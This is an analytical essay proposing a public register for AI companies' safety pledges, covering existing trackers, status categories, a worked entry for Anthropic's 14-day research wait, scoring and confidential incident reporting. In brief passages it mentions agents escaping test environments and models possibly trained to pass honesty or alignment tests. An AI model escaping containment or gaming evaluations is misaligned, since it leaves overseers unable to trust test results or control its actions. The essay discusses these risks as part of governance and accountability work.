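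The public change log on the UK government's page for the Seoul commitments shows that officials published the list of signatories on 21 May 2024 and added more companies on 7 February 2025, three days before the promised frameworks were due. The log entry doesn't name the added companies or say when they agreed, so readers can't use it to work out how long each had to comply. METR's list partly makes up for this by giving the dates when companies published and updated their frameworks and naming the signatories that hadn't published one.

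AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, links to the official text and notes which copy its summary relies on. Its summary of the Seoul commitments relies on a copy from 22 September 2024, before the UK added more companies. It also labels the commitments "proposed" and not yet enacted, which suits a bill better than a promise that companies had already made.

The Midas Project rated each signatory in its Seoul Commitment Tracker in February 2025, and Watchtower has followed the policies since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on much more than their promises, with ten indicators on information sharing alone. The index allows comparisons over time, and Axios noted that Meta had risen from sixth to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. But a company's rank can rise because others got worse, so it is a poor measure of whether the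 company kept its word.

*Artificial Guarantees*, compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, compares what AI companies and their leaders say with what they do. One entry pairs Amodei's statement that AI could cause large-scale destruction within a few years with his company's lobbying in California. That may be inconsistent, but he hadn't promised anything. Like Watchtower, the collection concentrates on failures, so readers can't use either to calculate the share of promises that companies keep.

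### What a pledge register would record

A pledge register would start from the promises and follow each one until it fell due. Every entry needs eight fields:

- Exact wording, copied in full. Paraphrase hides the loopholes.
- Signatory, meaning the legal entity and the responsible officer.
- Date of the promise, recorded separately for each company that joins later.
- Due date. A promise that recurs, such as a test before every release, gets a new line each time.
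- Evidence, with links to whatever supports the verdict.
- Who checked, including what they could see, who paid them and what the company could redact or veto.
- Status.
- Archived earlier versions, each with its date, so that nobody has to reconstruct the record later, as happened with science-based climate targets.

The status field stays at "not yet due" until the due date, unless the company replaces, withdraws or stops mentioning the promise first. After the due date, the field can take one of seven values.

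| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The company did everything it promised by the due date, and someone outside it has seen the evidence | Anthropic had a published framework by the Seoul deadline |
| Partly kept | The company did some of it, or did it late | xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a fuller framework six months later |
| Missed | The due date passed and the evidence shows that the company didn't do it | Xcel Energy's 2017 emissions target |
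| Lapsed | The company stopped mentioning the promise without reporting it as met, missed or withdrawn | Finnair's 2020 target |
| Replaced | The company put a different promise in its place | Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause |
| Withdrawn | The company publicly cancelled it and put nothing in its place | Banks' membership pledges to the Net-Zero Banking Alliance |
| Cannot be verified | The company says it kept the promise, but nobody outside has seen enough to judge | Inflection's account of how it guards its weights |

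The register needs a rule for promises marked "replaced", or companies could escape any promise by rewriting it. Whoever maintains the register should keep the old entry open and judge the company against the original wording on the original date. If the new promise is stricter, a company that keeps it will normally have kept the old one too. The rule would matter immediately, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called developers' weakened promises to pause a "moving goalpost".

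### Anthropic's 14-day wait as an entry

The promise to wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research is a good test for the register because it includes a number but still leaves a lot open. Häggström (2026) reproduces the passage in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

| Field | Entry on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | The full passage, which includes "For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier" and describes the wait as an experiment |
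| Signatory | Anthropic, through its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Date | 30 November 2026 |
| Due date | Fourteen days after training ends, for each model covered |
| Evidence | None yet |
| Who checked | Nobody yet; METR has a team inside the company |
| Status | Not yet due |
| Earlier versions | None; Anthropic may lengthen the wait |

No wait that began on or after the announcement can end before 14 December, so the empty fields aren't suspicious yet.

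An outsider can check that Anthropic made the promise, notice if it edits the passage, and see when a model goes on sale. But whether the company kept its word depends on facts that only people inside the company know.

The promise doesn't make clear when training ends. Developers usually train a model in stages, and the model may be useful before the last stage finishes. Read literally, the promise covers only the 14 days after training, so researchers could use an unfinished version the week before. It is also unclear whose frontier the model must advance. If it is the whole industry's, a model slightly behind a competitor's best would need no wait.

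The promise also covers only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". That probably includes using the new model to speed up the company's chips, but probably not using it to find security holes. Using it to tidy a shared code library could fall under the promise or outside it.

METR could settle some of this if Anthropic showed it the records of which staff used which model and when. It could then report whether it found any capabilities research in the logs for the 14 days, without revealing anything a competitor could use. If METR doesn't look, or can't publish, the accurate status will be "cannot be verified", even if Anthropic kept its promise.

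The company could make the promise much easier to check by adding a few sentences. It could define the end of training as the last change to the version that staff first use, ban research with earlier versions too, and publish the start date of each wait within a month of release. It could also set a date for deciding whether the experiment continues. Without one, the experiment could end without a decision, and the promise would lapse.

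Whether 14 days is long enough is a separate question. Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days from every developer. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project's response, estimates that a 14-day wait kept up throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and that the longer wait would delay it by about two months. Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop, assumes six more generations of models before humans lose control, for a total wait of 84 days. He finds the offer so small that he can hardly describe it. A register can link to such estimates, but they should not affect the pledge's status, because Anthropic could keep its promise perfectly even if Häggström is right that it offers too little.

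### Scoring a company

Suppose ten of a developer's promises have come due. It kept five, missed one and let one lapse, and nobody can verify the other three. Its keep rate depends on how the register counts those three.

| Treatment of the three unverifiable promises | Calculation | Keep rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as broken | 5 ÷ 10 | 50% |
| Leave them out | 5 ÷ 7 | 71% |
| Count them as kept | 8 ÷ 10 | 80% |

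The register should publish the whole range, 50 to 80 per cent. The middle figure assumes that the company kept its unverifiable promises about as often as its verifiable ones, but the evidence on lapsed climate targets suggests that companies keep unverifiable promises less often.

Publishing only the middle figure would also reward secrecy. If the company hid its one missed promise, leaving four promises unverifiable, the middle figure would rise from 71 to 83 per cent (5 ÷ 6). The top of the range would rise to 90 per cent, but the bottom would stay at 50. A company can raise the bottom only by keeping more promises or letting someone check them. If an evaluator with inside access confirmed that the company had kept two of the original three unverifiable promises and broken the third, the range would shrink to a single figure of 70 per cent.

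With only ten promises, each one changes a company's score by ten points, so a small gap between two companies means little. The register should also flag promises that a company was already keeping when it made them, because a few easy points, like some of those in the White House scores, could make almost any company's record look good.

### What to report in confidence

Public naming is poorly suited to some kinds of information. A full account of how a developer guards its model weights would help a thief, so the register should record whether an outside tester got in, but not how. Near-misses are harder to record because the people who know about them have good reason to keep quiet.

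Aviation dealt with this problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, then invited pilots to report their mistakes, but many didn't trust an agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the scheme instead.

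Pilots and air traffic controllers who report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System give their names so that NASA's analysts can call them with questions. The analysts then remove anything that identifies the person or the airline and publish what they learned. The FAA will normally impose no fine or suspension for an unintentional breach if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A separate board investigates accidents in public and names the airline.

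AI developers could copy that division. They would report an agent that almost got out of its test environment to a confidential scheme, while an incident in which an agent got out and damaged somebody else's systems would go on the public record under the developer's name. Amodei's outline for legislation already includes public disclosure of serious incidents. A developer's promise to take part in the confidential scheme could still be listed in the register as a named pledge. Ranking companies by the number of reports they file would be a mistake, because a company with many reports may just be more honest.

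The scheme would protect anonymity less well in AI than in American aviation, which has hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so anyone in the field might guess which one a report described. The analysts would probably have to publish the flaw and the fix, and leave out most details of what happened.

Competition law is another reason to pool results. Developers that told one another when they planned to train or release models might be accused of collusion, whatever their motives. A neutral body can collect the figures and publish only totals. Until 2023, American antitrust officials treated some such exchanges in health care as low-risk if an outsider collected the data from at least five companies and none supplied more than a quarter of it. Frontier AI developers would struggle to meet even that test. Pooling also doesn't fix the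 weakness of the aggregate pledge, so a neutral body should check each developer's figures separately and name the developers that let it.

### Objections to keeping score

A public list of broken pledges could punish the developers that took on real obligations and spare those that took on none, since they have no promises to break. This objection has some merit. Gallagher reports that when California's SB 53 was about to take effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that was much thinner than its voluntary policy and had no binding safeguards. An auditor who compared Anthropic's conduct with that document would probably pass the company.

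A register can reduce the problem by listing the topics on which other developers have made promises, such as weight security or testing before internal use. A blank beside a company's name would then be visible, much as the Environmental Defense Fund's list of refusals exposed abstainers in 1997. Vague promises would also tend to be rated "cannot be verified", which would lower the bottom of the range. Neither measure prevents a company from making many precise but trivial promises. Preventing that requires someone other than the company to write the minimum standard. Gallagher points to accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board.

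Tracking might also drive companies to leave a pledge. The evidence from other industries is mildly reassuring, since members of Vietnam's garment programme and the climate-target list did not leave en masse when they faced exposure. But both had hundreds or thousands of members, while only six developers signed the White House Accord. If one left, the accord would lose a sixth of its signatories, and that company might account for a much larger share of the risk. Recent experience suggests that developers are more likely to stay and rewrite the promise, which is a reason to archive every version. A register can also keep recording a company's own published promises after it leaves a joint pledge, so leaving wouldn't end the scrutiny.

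The hardest objection is that companies improve only what someone measures, as some garment factories and power companies seem to have done. After Grok Code Fast 1, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent on the MASK test, just under the limit of 50. The model may have been more honest, or xAI may have trained it until it passed. Cotra raises the same doubt about alignment tests generally, because training may simply teach a model to do well on them.

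Some of the garment evidence is more hopeful, since most factories improved on both published and unpublished standards. This may be because inspectors still checked everything, so managers couldn't safely ignore the unpublished questions. An AI evaluator with inside access could work in a similar way, checking far more than the register publishes and changing some of the tests without notice. The developer then wouldn't know which of the promises the public wasn't following would be checked next.
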